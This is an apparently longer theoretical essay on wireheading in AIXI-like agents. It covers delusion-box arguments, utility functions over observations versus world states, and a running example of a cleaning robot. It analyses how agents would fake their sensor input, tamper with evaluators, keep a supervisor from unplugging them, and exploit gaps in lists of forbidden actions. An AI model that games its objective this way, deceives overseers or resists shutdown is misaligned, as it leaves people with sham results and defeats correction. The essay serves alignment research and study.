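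In the earlier example with two buttons, the left button had an expected total of 2 and the right button 2.4. An agent that has already collected 5 compares 7 with 7.4 and still presses the right button.

The assumption that the probabilities add up to one can fail, because some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter handle that case rigorously and recover AIXI's usual value function for nonnegative rewards.

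Expressing an arbitrary utility function $U$ over actions and observations as a reward signal is harder than the reverse. One can try setting every reward to 0 until the last step and then giving the reward $r_m=U(h)$, so that the total reward equals $U(h)$. For a real agent, this requires a device in the environment that records every action and observation, evaluates $U$ on the record and sends the agent the result. The values of $U$ must also fit into the bounded range that AIXI allows for rewards.

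Even if the device works perfectly, AIXI doesn't know what it computes. A utility maximizer has $U$ from the first step, but AIXI has to infer it from the rewards, and under this scheme it has seen nothing but zeros until its life is over. The designers can help by paying in instalments. If $U$ also assigns values to unfinished histories, they can set

$$r_i=U(h_i)-U(h_{i-1}),$$

where $h_i$ is the history up to step $i$. In the sum, all the intermediate values cancel and leave $U(h_m)-U(h_0)$, which differs from $U(h_m)$ only by a constant. AIXI now gets some feedback at every step where the value changes, as a child does in a game of hot and cold.

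Giving the reward in instalments doesn't change the fact that the device is part of the environment. AIXI therefore also considers futures in which it has rewired the device, and in those futures the total reward is no longer $U(h)$. We can turn rewards into a utility function just by defining one, but turning a utility function into rewards requires a device that keeps working even though a very capable agent has a reason to break it.

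This is a limited answer to an old question in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a received number. Wyeth and Hutter note that results on when a reward sum can represent preferences typically rely on Markov assumptions, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. AIXI's environments don't satisfy this, because what happens next can depend on the whole history.

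### Is it strictly harder?

Heinisch calls the utility function approach "strictly harder" than specifying rewards, because the designers have to know the utility function ahead of time, and because a utility function can always represent a reward system. The second reason doesn't support the claim, since designers who can't think of a better utility function can always use the sum of the rewards and be no worse off.

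The first reason is a good one. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, there are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ histories of ten steps, and $U$ must assign a value to each of them before the agent acts. Bob, with his button, only has to react to the ten percepts that occur. He can also decide as he goes, and he may recognize a clean floor without being able to define one.

Designers don't fill in a million values by hand. They write a short rule that covers all the histories, so any mistakes are in the rule. If the rule for Bob's floor had been "the last picture shows no dirt", sweeping the dirt under the carpet would have scored as well as cleaning. Ring and Orseau describe a robot that is meant to explore and is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It will soon discover that driving in circles is optimal. Their example concerns a reward, but the same rule written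 as a utility function would fail in the same way, and the designers would have to commit to it before they could watch the robot circle.

A utility function is harder to specify for some environments than for others. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, stresses that the function is part of the agent's definition and must exist from the first time step. This is no obstacle in chess, because the programmer knows the environment completely. But the programmer has only partial knowledge of the physical world, and Hay adds that we don't know what we want well enough to write it into a program.

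Hay also identifies a difficulty unrelated to human values. An agent can learn to predict percepts by trial and error, because the next percept shows whether the prediction was right. But it can't in general learn to infer the effect $z$ from the history this way, because nothing ever reveals the true $z$. A reward maximizer avoids this problem because the only effect it cares about is its reward, which is part of the history.

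However, this comparison makes rewards look easier to use than they are. Handing out rewards is easy, but Hay points out that they achieve what we want only if the environment contains some robust structure that ties them to the things we care about. If that structure is imperfect, we may get what we literally asked for instead of what we want. If AIXI could replace Bob, the structure would have to withstand AIXI itself. Writing $U$ is certainly harder than giving Bob a button, but it is much less clear that it is harder than giving him a button that AIXI cannot take over.

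### Is it strictly safer?

Heinisch adds that the approach is "strictly safer", for the same reasons. The inclusion of rewards does support the weaker claim that, if designers may choose any utility function, including reward sums, their safest choice is at least as safe as the safest reward sum.

But this claim is about the best choice of utility function, and we can infer little from it about the one somebody will actually write. For example, $U=r_1+\cdots+r_m$ is also a utility function, and an agent maximizing it would do everything to Bob that AIXI does.

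The set of utility functions is so large that it is unsurprising that it contains a safe one. For any program $\pi$ that specifies an agent's action after every history, we can define $U(h)=1$ if every action in $h$ is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and $U(h)=0$ otherwise. The agent maximizes this function by following $\pi$ exactly, so some utility function produces every behaviour that anyone can program, safe or unsafe. But to write a safe utility function this way, the designers would already need a safe program.

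A fixed $U$ can also be more dangerous than Bob. Suppose the robot can clean carefully, or clean fast and knock over a vase. The camera records a finished job with probability 0.8 in the careful case and 0.9 in the fast one. Bob, who likes the vase, pushes the button with probability 0.8 after careful work and 0.1 after the crash. If the robot is too weak to deceive or replace him, the reward maximizer works carefully. The utility maximizer compares 0.8 with 0.9 and breaks the vase, because nobody thought of mentioning it in $U$. (As before, I have invented these numbers.)

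The agent still has reasons to manipulate Bob, because he can reduce its score even though he no longer supplies it. If there is a 10 percent chance that he will unplug the robot before it has finished, cleaning is worth only $0.9\cdot 0.8=0.72$, and keeping him away from the plug would raise that value by up to 0.08.

Mennen's objection, the most important limit on what the change can achieve, is that the utility function still depends on what the agent observes rather than on the actual state of the world. Mennen grants that this is a little better than before, since $U$ also takes the agent's actions as input and could penalize those that look like attempts at wireheading. But the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of forbidden actions, so the list would have to be perfect.

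So "strictly safer" is too strong. For every $U$ that ignores the outside evaluator's output, the change removes one motive, which is to tamper with the evaluator for a higher score. That is a real gain with a capable agent, but with a weak agent that Bob can supervise, it may not be worth losing his ability to object to the vase.

### Four agents from one template

The reward is only one possible utility function. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, obtained four very different agents from AIXI by changing only the utility function and the horizon. Ring and Orseau use the same four agents in their companion paper on the delusion box.

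Their template has three adjustable parts. The utility function $u(h)$ scores the history at each step, the horizon function $w(t,k)$ determines how much the score at step $k$ matters to an agent that is deciding at step $t$, and the prior $\rho$ contains the agent's beliefs about its environment. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,v_t(hae),$$
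$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha).$$

This is expectimax again, except that the history at each step, whose length is $|h|$, adds its own weighted score. Heinisch's formula is the case where $w$ is 1 at the last step $m$ and 0 at every other step, so only the complete history adds a score.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | 1 up to $m$ steps ahead, then 0 |
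| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations show that the goal is reached, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 up to $m$ steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

With the universal prior $\xi$ in place of $\rho$, the reward-seeking agent is AIXI.

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal at most once, and its horizon function $w$ halves the value of success with each step of delay. Reaching the goal for certain in five steps is worth $1/32$. A gamble that reaches it in three steps with probability one half, and otherwise never, is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18=1/16$, so the agent gambles. A designer who wanted a more reliable agent would have to change $w$, even if the utility function $u$ described the goal perfectly.

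The other two agents have utility functions that describe no state of the world at all. They depend on the relation between the percepts and the agent's own beliefs. The prediction-seeking agent guesses the percept that $\rho$ makes most probable and scores a point when it is right. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to end up with a history that was as improbable as possible beforehand, because such a history contradicts as many of the environment programs as possible. (Its utility is negative, which is outside the range from 0 to 1 that the template prescribes, but adding 1 would repair this.)

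Suppose both agents can watch either a blank wall or someone tossing a coin. They know the wall will stay blank, but they cannot predict the tosses. Over 100 steps, the prediction-seeking agent expects 100 points from the wall and 50 from the coin, so it watches the wall. With $m=10$, the knowledge-seeking agent assigns probability 1 to the sequence of blank percepts and $1/1024$ to each possible sequence of tosses. It expects a utility of −1 from the wall and about −0.001 from the coin, so it watches the coin.

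## Will the new agent still falsify its own observations?

Heinisch's agent no longer raises its score by deceiving Bob, because Bob no longer supplies the score. But its utility function still gets all its information about the world through the agent's sensors. Ring and Orseau considered whether reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would rewrite their own inputs if they could. They argue that three of the four would, including two that have no reward signal.

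### A box between the agent and the world

Their thought experiment splits the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains the things the designers care about, such as Bob and his floor. Every observation that comes out of it passes through a delusion box before the agent receives it. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),$$

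where $d_t$ is a program that the agent itself has chosen. Each action therefore has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The second part goes to the inner environment and might move a robot's arm. The first part is the code that the box runs.

At the start, the box passes on every observation unchanged. If the agent programs it to output a picture of a clean floor, the agent receives that picture whatever the floor looks like.

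The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. To AIXI, an inner environment with a box in front of it is just another program, so the agent has to discover the box by experience. Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough for $P(DB)$, its belief that the box exists, to be as high as their arguments require. They also assume the inner environment has no access to the program $d_t$, so Bob can't find out about the deception by reading the agent's code.

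The box stands for any mechanism that gives an agent control over data close to its sensors, such as a screen in front of a lens or a spliced cable. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world is likely to find such a mechanism, because it will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

The reward-seeking agent has the simplest use for the box. Its reward is one of the numbers that pass through the box, so the agent can have the box replace that number with 1, the maximum, at every step.

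To see when this pays, count values as fractions of the largest possible reward. Let $\bar r$ be the reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Programming the box earns 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't, so this plan is worth at least $P(DB)$. Leaving the box alone earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so this plan is worth at most

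$$P(DB)\cdot\bar r+(1-P(DB))\cdot 1=1-P(DB)(1-\bar r).$$

The agent will use the box, at the latest, when the first value exceeds the second:

$$P(DB)>1-P(DB)(1-\bar r)\iff P(DB)(2-\bar r)>1\iff P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is $2/3$. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work has to be about 91 percent sure that the box exists before using it, and one that expects nothing has to be 50 percent sure. Higher rewards for honest work therefore delay the agent's use of the box but don't prevent it, because the threshold stays below 1 for every $\bar r$ below 1, and the agent's belief in a box that really exists can keep rising.

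The calculation uses pessimistic assumptions about the box, namely that a failed attempt yields nothing and that honest work yields the maximum if there is no box. If the agent expects 0.5 from honest work whether or not the box exists, it prefers the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds 0.5. If the agent loses nothing by a failed attempt, any positive probability is enough.

Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a human drug user, but the agent can still reason and receive information. It has to overwrite only the reward in each observation, so it still sees Bob, the floor and the plug. They also note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not stop the agent from using the box. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful, and the box is useful by the agent's own measure.

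### An agent without a reward uses it too

Removing the reward signal is not enough to stop an agent from using the delusion box. The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though it receives no external reward. It computes its own score from its observations, which makes it an observation-utility maximizer in Dewey's sense.

The agent halves the value of success with every step of delay. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions that honest work takes. If the agent programs the box to produce the string, it succeeds after $n$ steps, provided that the box exists. This plan is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$. Without the box, even certain success is worth no more than $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

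$$P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}>2^{-l}\iff P(DB)>2^{\,n-l}.$$

Suppose the goal is a record of three pictures in order: dirt on the floor, dirt above the bin, and an empty floor. If honest cleaning takes eight actions, the threshold is $2^{3-8}=1/32$, or about 0.03. An agent that thinks the box has a 10 percent chance of existing expects at least $0.1/8=0.0125$ from programming it and at most $1/256\approx 0.004$ from cleaning.

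Harder tasks make the box more attractive. If honest work takes 20 actions and the record still consists of three pictures, the threshold drops to $2^{-17}$, about 1 in 131,000.

Designers could try to remove the box's speed advantage by demanding a record as long as the honest work. With $n=l$ the threshold is 1, so the argument no longer guarantees that the agent will use the box. The agent may still use it, though, because the box can be more reliable than honest work. If honest work succeeds with probability 0.8, and the box always works if it exists, the agent compares $0.8\cdot 2^{-l}$ with $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-l}$ (ignoring second attempts) and uses the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds 0.8.

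The word "wireheading" comes from rats with an electrode in the brain, so it does not obviously apply to an agent without a reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that the delusion box is a natural way to extend the term to such agents. He reasons that, for a reward-seeking agent, the box is a precise analogue of the bar the rat presses, because the agent's action raises its observed reward.

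The goal-seeking agent does worse than the reward-seeking one in one respect, because it sees nothing of the real floor while the box produces the three pictures. Its score depends on the observations themselves, so it cannot overwrite a single number and keep the rest of its input.

### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent preferred a blank wall to a coin because it could predict the wall. With the box, it can make any scene look like a blank wall.

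Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will become convinced that the box exists before it understands the world behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the environments that still fit the history, so the agent makes roughly $\log_2(1/w)$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight $w$. Suppose that all environments with a box have a combined weight of $1/32$, while the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. About 5 errors can convince the agent that there is some box, but learning which world lies behind it could take about 1,000. Once environments with a box hold more than half the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence, because every real observation might cause another error.

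The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference. It wants a history that contradicts as many environment programs as possible, and observations it has written itself contradict none of the programs that include a box. If it orders the box to output an irregular sequence of ten black and white pictures, every program with a box predicts that sequence, so the agent learns nothing about which of them is true. If it watches ten real coin tosses instead, it can rule out all the programs that predicted a different result.

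The agent tries to make $\rho(h)$ small. Faking observations cannot reduce it below $\rho(Q_B)$, the combined weight of all environments with a box. Observations from the inner environment can reduce it further, towards the weight of the single true program.

Ring and Orseau argue that a variant of the agent "will not consistently use" the box, which is a weaker claim than that it never will. This variant plans with full knowledge of the true environment but still scores histories by the beliefs of an ordinary learner. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Occasional use might be harmless. For example, a filter that swaps black and white does not reduce the agent's knowledge, because the agent can work out the original picture from the swapped one.

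Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The two thresholds follow from the assumptions about the box by ordinary algebra. The argument about prediction relies on an approximate count of errors, and the one about knowledge extends its conclusion from the fully informed agent to the learning one without proof.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for an artificial general intelligence, but that doesn't help Bob much. The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because its utility depends on how much its history rules out, and it cannot increase that by sending itself messages. Utility from a clean floor lacks this property. If the designers added a large enough bonus for pictures of a clean floor, the agent would have a reason to fake them.

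### A third plan for Bob's floor

Bob's robot scores 1 if its camera records all the dirt going into the bin, so it cleaned the floor instead of showing Bob a photograph. Now suppose it can also put a screen in front of its own camera and play a film of dirt going into the bin, and that this produces a satisfactory record with probability 0.99. (Like the other numbers about Bob's floor, this one is invented.)

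| Plan | Floor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | Clean | 0.8 |
| Hide the dirt and show Bob a photograph | Dirty | 0 |
| Play the camera a film | Dirty | 0.99 |

The agent plays the film and leaves the dirt where it is. If it had depended on Bob's button, it would have gained nothing from the film as long as Bob inspected the floor himself. The new utility function gives the agent a motive to fool the camera instead of Bob.

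The agent in this example does not need to believe that the floor is clean. It chose to put up the screen, and the environment programs it considers likely all contain a screen and a dirty floor. Its predictions are correct, but it ranks possible futures with a function that depends only on the pictures.

*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the general gap between observations and goals with an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives sense data, perhaps from a video camera pointed at the room, but people want it to produce a result in the environment.

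The agent's choice depends on how difficult the two plans are. If the film worked only 70 percent of the time, the agent would choose cleaning, which scores 0.8. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same condition for powerful AI systems that use predictive models. If tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people may inadvertently build systems that find creative ways to corrupt the measurements. This makes it risky to give a capable agent a hard task, because the honest plan is then the one likely to fail.

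### Does the problem vanish?

Demski and Garrabrant seem to contradict all this in "Embedded Agency". They imagine AIXI with a reward button, then move the button inside the agent as a black box that issues rewards based on what is happening. Even if the box punishes attempts to modify it, an agent that wants high output from the box will still have a motive to hack it.

Demski and Garrabrant then describe an agent that runs the expected outcomes of its plans through the actual box. It evaluates the plan of hacking the box in the same way, and the plan gets a bad score. They find it striking that a reward-seeking agent will work against each of the many strategies designers can try to prevent wireheading, but "the problem vanishes" when designers switch to an observation-utility maximizer.

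The goal-seeking agent is an observation-utility maximizer, and it still has a problem, though a different one from that in the "Embedded Agency" passage. That passage describes an agent that tampers with the evaluator by taking control of the button or the box. The delusion box instead lets an agent tamper with its observations.

Bob's robot has no motive to replace $U$ with a more generous function, because its current $U$ would still score the resulting record, which shows dirt on the floor. But if it keeps $U$ and plays the film, the record shows dirt going into the bin, and $U$ assigns that future 1. Evaluating plans with the current utility function, as Demski and Garrabrant recommend, does not protect against a false record.

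Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to separate the two problems. An action can raise the score by changing the function that computes it, or by changing how the function's input relates to the state of the world. An agent that evaluates plans with its current function has no reason to change that function to raise the score, at least under some assumptions about what else the function affects. But if the score depends on the whole history, as in the design that Everitt and colleagues identify with Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, the agent can still raise it by changing how its sensors depict the world, which changes its observations and therefore the score.

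Demski makes much the same distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calling the agent's motive to hack its reward system "the easy problem of wireheading" and saying that observation-utility agents avoid it. In Demski's next example, designers train a classifier to recognize bridge-building and use it to drive an agent. Even an observation-utility agent driven by this classifier has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera.

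The post's "hard problem of wireheading" is a separate problem that arises when the utility function depends on what a human likes, because the agent may then be able to manipulate the human's preferences. In a comment on the distinction, Everitt matched the easy problem to tampering with the reward function and the hard one to tampering with the feedback that trains it, but he could not fit the delusion box into either category.

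Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less motive to fake its observations if its utility function uses the same ones, because the agent may need the information they contain. For example, a robot that puts a screen in front of its only camera can't see the stairs. Heinisch's formula meets this condition, since $U$ scores the same history from which the agent learns.

The agent may lose little by faking its observations, though. The robot can stop moving before it puts up the screen. If it has a microphone that $U$ ignores, it can also listen to the room while the camera records the film. The agent loses less by faking the data its utility function uses when it can learn more from other data.

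### Punishing suspicious actions

Since $U$ takes actions as well as percepts as input, the designers could try to forbid the film by setting $U(h)=0$ for every history in which the robot puts a screen in front of its camera. The value of the film then falls from 0.99 to 0, and if the robot has no other way to falsify its observations, it cleans the floor.

A capable robot will have other ways to falsify its observations. It could turn its camera towards a painting of a clean floor, use a doll's house with a miniature bin, or feed the film directly into the camera's cable. Mennen's point that the prohibition would have to be perfect follows from the maximum in the formula, because the agent compares all available plans and takes the best one that the prohibition doesn't cover.

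So blocking most of the tricks is not enough. Suppose there are 20 tricks that work better than cleaning, and the designers think of each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that they think of all 20 is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. In the other 88 percent of cases, the robot finds a trick they missed. If there are 100 tricks and the designers think of each with probability 0.99, they still have only about a 37 percent chance of thinking of them all.

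A larger penalty wouldn't change these figures. In this example, subtracting anything more than 0.19 from the value of a trick that works with probability 0.99 makes the trick worse than cleaning. Subtracting a million would do the same to the tricks on the list, but it wouldn't affect tricks that aren't on it.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* makes a similar argument about training. Designers can show the classifier negative examples in which someone puts a television in front of the camera, but they cannot anticipate every example they will need. The problem gets worse if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. Heinisch's $U$ is fixed by definition, so its list of forbidden actions never improves, while the agent keeps learning about cameras.

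Deciding what should be on the list is also hard. The command "turn 30 degrees to the left" is innocent if the bin is there but deceptive if a painting is there. Everitt and colleagues run into this problem when they define input tampering. Turning its head is a permissible way for an agent to change its observations. If the agent holds a picture in front of its camera, the camera still works, but the observations no longer correspond to the features of the world that matter for the task. A rule against this has to take account of where the dirt really is, but $U$'s only evidence about the dirt is the camera record.

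The designers could prohibit everything the robot might do to its camera, but then it couldn't wipe dust off the lens. The prohibition would remove some tricks but make the remaining ones more competitive with honest cleaning. If the success rate of honest cleaning falls from 80 to 60 percent, a remaining trick that works 70 percent of the time, which the robot previously had no reason to use, is now better than cleaning.

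In the extreme case, the designers could prohibit every action except those of one program that reliably does the task. Everitt and colleagues confirm that this would remove the motive to falsify observations. In their grid world with the fake diamonds, such a utility function gives a positive value to just one route: up by one square, then rightwards, then no further movement. But to write any utility function of this kind, the designers would already need the program they wanted the agent to find.

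*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* suggests a restriction on the agent's actions that is defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't have to list every act that would count as wireheading. But that agent uses its reward signal as evidence about the right utility function, whereas the utility function of Heinisch's agent is certain from the start.

For a fixed $U$, the most useful information may be in the part of the history that the agent recorded before it tampered with anything. If the early pictures show the robot carrying a screen towards its own camera, they are good evidence that the later pictures come from a film. A utility function that scores each picture separately doesn't use this evidence. To use it, $U$ would have to infer what happened in the room from the whole record, as Hay's agent does when it estimates the probability of each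 effect.

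## Can the utility function refer to the world instead of the observations?

Bob wanted a clean floor, but his robot's utility function scores pictures, so the robot plays a film in front of its camera. In 2012, Bill Hibbard and Mennen each proposed a way to score the floor instead of the pictures. Hibbard's agent infers a model of its environment from the history and evaluates what happens in the model. Mennen's agent evaluates every environment program that could have produced the history.

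Both proposals rely on the agent's beliefs about things its sensors don't detect. The robot that hangs a screen in front of its camera can still predict that there is dirt behind it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy, and looking at a photograph of happy dogs wouldn't make them any happier.

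In 1974, Robert Nozick asked whether you would enter a machine that gave you the most pleasant delusions but made you useless to the real world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares a reward maximizer to someone who would enter, and an agent that maximizes the utility of the world's actual state to someone who would not.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard describes environments by programs that may involve chance. Each program $q$ has a prior probability $\rho(q)$, which is $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in his examples, and it assigns a probability $P(h\mid q)$ to the history $h$. The first step is to find the most probable program given the history:

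$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

For example, suppose one program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and another, 2 bits shorter, outputs each with probability 0.5. The shorter program's prior is four times as large. After the observations 1, 0, 1, the longer program assigns them probability $0.8\cdot0.2\cdot0.8=0.128$ and the shorter one $0.125$, so the agent selects the shorter program. After ten observations with eight 1s, the longer program assigns them about 6.9 times as much probability as the shorter one. This exceeds the factor of four in the prior, so the agent switches to the longer program.

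The second step is to compute utility from the selected program, $q_0=\lambda(h)$. This program has internal states, which might include the position of every piece of dirt. Let $z$ be a possible history of these states. The agent can't observe $z$, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

If $u_{q_0}$ is 1 when the dirt is in the bin and 0 otherwise, and the model gives the dirt a 90 percent chance of being there, then $u(h)=0.9$. Hay's agent also averaged over unobserved effects. In Hibbard's version, the effects are internal states of a program the agent has learned.

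The utility function must exist from the first step, before the agent has learned a model, so the designers write a specification and a procedure that searches the learned model for something that matches it. The specification might consist of text, images or sounds. For the first $M$ steps, the agent follows a separate training utility function that makes it learn a model, then switches to the real one. Designers who know nothing about the environment can't write such a specification, but Hibbard replies that they couldn't write a good function of the observations either.

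### An agent that leaves its camera alone

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that we can picture as a lamp. Every fourth step, the environment randomly sets the lamp to on or off, and the lamp stays that way in between. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent sees the lamp through a camera, but it can also replace the camera's picture with one it chooses, so it has a simple delusion box.

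During training, the agent can learn that the lamp is distinct from the picture. Suppose the picture has just changed from off to on. The agent overwrites it with "off" for a step or two and then stops, and the picture shows "on" again. Something other than the picture must have stored this value, so an accurate model needs a separate variable for the lamp. The designers' specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then matches this variable.

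If the agent leaves the camera alone, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it always overwrites the picture, it learns nothing about the lamp and averages 0.5. Overwriting would score higher than leaving the camera alone if the utility function compared the guess with the picture, because the agent could then replace every picture with its own last guess.

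| The guess must match | Camera left alone | Picture always overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent doesn't need every picture, though. One honest look after each random setting is enough, so overwriting the other three pictures costs nothing and gains nothing. Hibbard's other example makes every look valuable. There the agent has to guess a hidden bit in a world that has a 1 percent chance at each step of departing from its usual sequence, so even one missed observation makes its guesses slightly worse. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, says that this agent guesses right 99 percent of the time if it keeps observing and 50 percent if it doesn't. (By his equations the first figure should be 100 percent, because the hidden bit always equals one that the agent saw a step earlier.)

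Hibbard says he has given examples, not a proof that some broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. He argues that, in general, an agent needs accurate estimates of the environment's state to maximize its utility, so it has to keep observing. He acknowledges that this argument no longer applies in a completely predictable environment once the agent has an accurate model.

In both examples, the agent gets utility for guessing correctly and can't affect what it guesses. Bob's floor is different because knowing its state doesn't make it cleaner. If cleaning works with probability 0.8, the robot will see a clean floor 80 percent of the time when it looks afterwards, so the expected utility is still 0.8. Looking helps only if the robot can clean again after a failure, which raises the probability of a clean floor to $0.8+0.2\cdot0.8=0.96$. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its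 view clear for as long as it can still clean. After that, it doesn't care whether it watches the floor or something else, and neither choice makes the floor dirtier.

Hibbard stresses that the utility function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Observations alone wouldn't be enough to infer that the robot is seeing a film it started itself.

The 2015 book also distinguishes the history so far, $h_m$, from the imagined future, $h$. The agent learns its model from $h_m$ and uses that model to evaluate $h$. So it can't make a plan look better by imagining misleading evidence that would later change its model. (The agent does update the model as its real history grows, which creates a separate problem about changing goals.)

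### Moving the utility inside the sum

Mennen's version keeps all of AIXI's programs. In AIXI's formula, the total reward multiplies the combined weight of the programs that fit an imagined future. Mennen moves it inside the sum over programs:

$$\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}=\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This is the rule $5(x+y)=5x+5y$. All the programs in the sum output the same percepts, so the rewards are the same for all of them. The agent is still AIXI, but the bracket is now at a point in the formula where it can refer to $q$. Mennen replaces it with a utility function of the program and the actions:

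$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

$U$ doesn't need the percepts as a separate input, because the program $q$ and the actions determine everything that happens, including the percepts. Evaluating a future means running $q$ on the actions, working out what happens everywhere in that world, and rating how desirable it is. Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded and adds a further condition for agents that live forever.

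In the earlier example, a 3-bit and a 5-bit program have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the dirt ends up in the bin in the first program and under the carpet in the second, $U$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the expected utility is 0.8.

If Hibbard's agent had to choose between these two programs, it would select the shorter one and assign the future a utility of 1. This could be dangerous if the less likely program described a disaster. If that program had a utility of −10, the average would be $0.8-2=-1.2$, but Hibbard's agent would still assign 1. However, his approach is more practical than Mennen's, which uses a sum with infinitely many terms. Hibbard shows that, for certain finite kinds of model, a computer can calculate the utility in finite time if it can use an approximate search for the best model.

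Heinisch showed in a later post that Mennen's version can't make an agent want anything that Heinisch's own couldn't. Given any $U(q,a_{1:m})$, one can define a function of the history alone,

$$U(h)=\frac{\sum_q U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}},$$

where both sums include only the programs that fit $h$. In the example this gives 0.8, and an agent that uses it in Heinisch's formula makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. One can also go the other way, by letting $U(q,a_{1:m})$ ignore everything in the program except the percepts it outputs.

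The robot therefore played the film because its designers had written a utility function that scored the pictures as if they were accurate, not because the function took a history as input. Mennen's formula makes it easier to write a better function, but the designers could still write the bad one again.

### Bob's floor, judged by the floor

Let $U(q,a_{1:m})=1$ if all the dirt ends up in the bin in the world that $q$ describes, and 0 otherwise. Until now, 0.8 was the probability that the camera would record a successful cleaning. Assume 0.8 is also the probability that cleaning really gets all the dirt into the bin.

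| Plan | Utility computed from the camera record | Utility computed from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hide the dirt and show Bob a photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Play the camera a film | 0.99 | 0 |

The robot now cleans the floor, because the film would leave the dirt there. The designers didn't have to anticipate screens, paintings or doll's houses, because none of these puts dirt in the bin. This is much better than listing forbidden actions, as long as $U$ can determine where the dirt is.

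### Finding the floor in a program

Mennen's $U$ has to depend on the dirt on the floor in every environment program, but a program is a string of bits with no part labelled "floor". One program might store the floor as a grid of clean and dirty squares, and another as the positions of all the molecules in the room. Each program also has endlessly many variants that produce the same output, such as ones that store its data in a different order.

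This can fail even in a tiny model. In one of Hibbard's examples, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", but he notes that the learned model might contain no such variable, or several. For the real world he suggests a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognize both John Smith and health. He assumes that algorithms for this exist and doesn't discuss how they would work. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* considers this a main drawback of the approach. If an agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't read, they may find it very hard to write a utility function that takes this representation as input.

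In the discussion of Mennen's post, Heinisch objected that the proposal solves wireheading only if the designers can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. She wrote that this was still the same problem phrased differently. Mennen thought AIXI could handle this easily, because if one program imitates another's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background, AIXI will consider both programs.

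I think they were answering different questions. AIXI will certainly consider the program in which a film hides a dirty floor, but this helps only if $U$ assigns that program a low utility, and AIXI's search doesn't ensure that.

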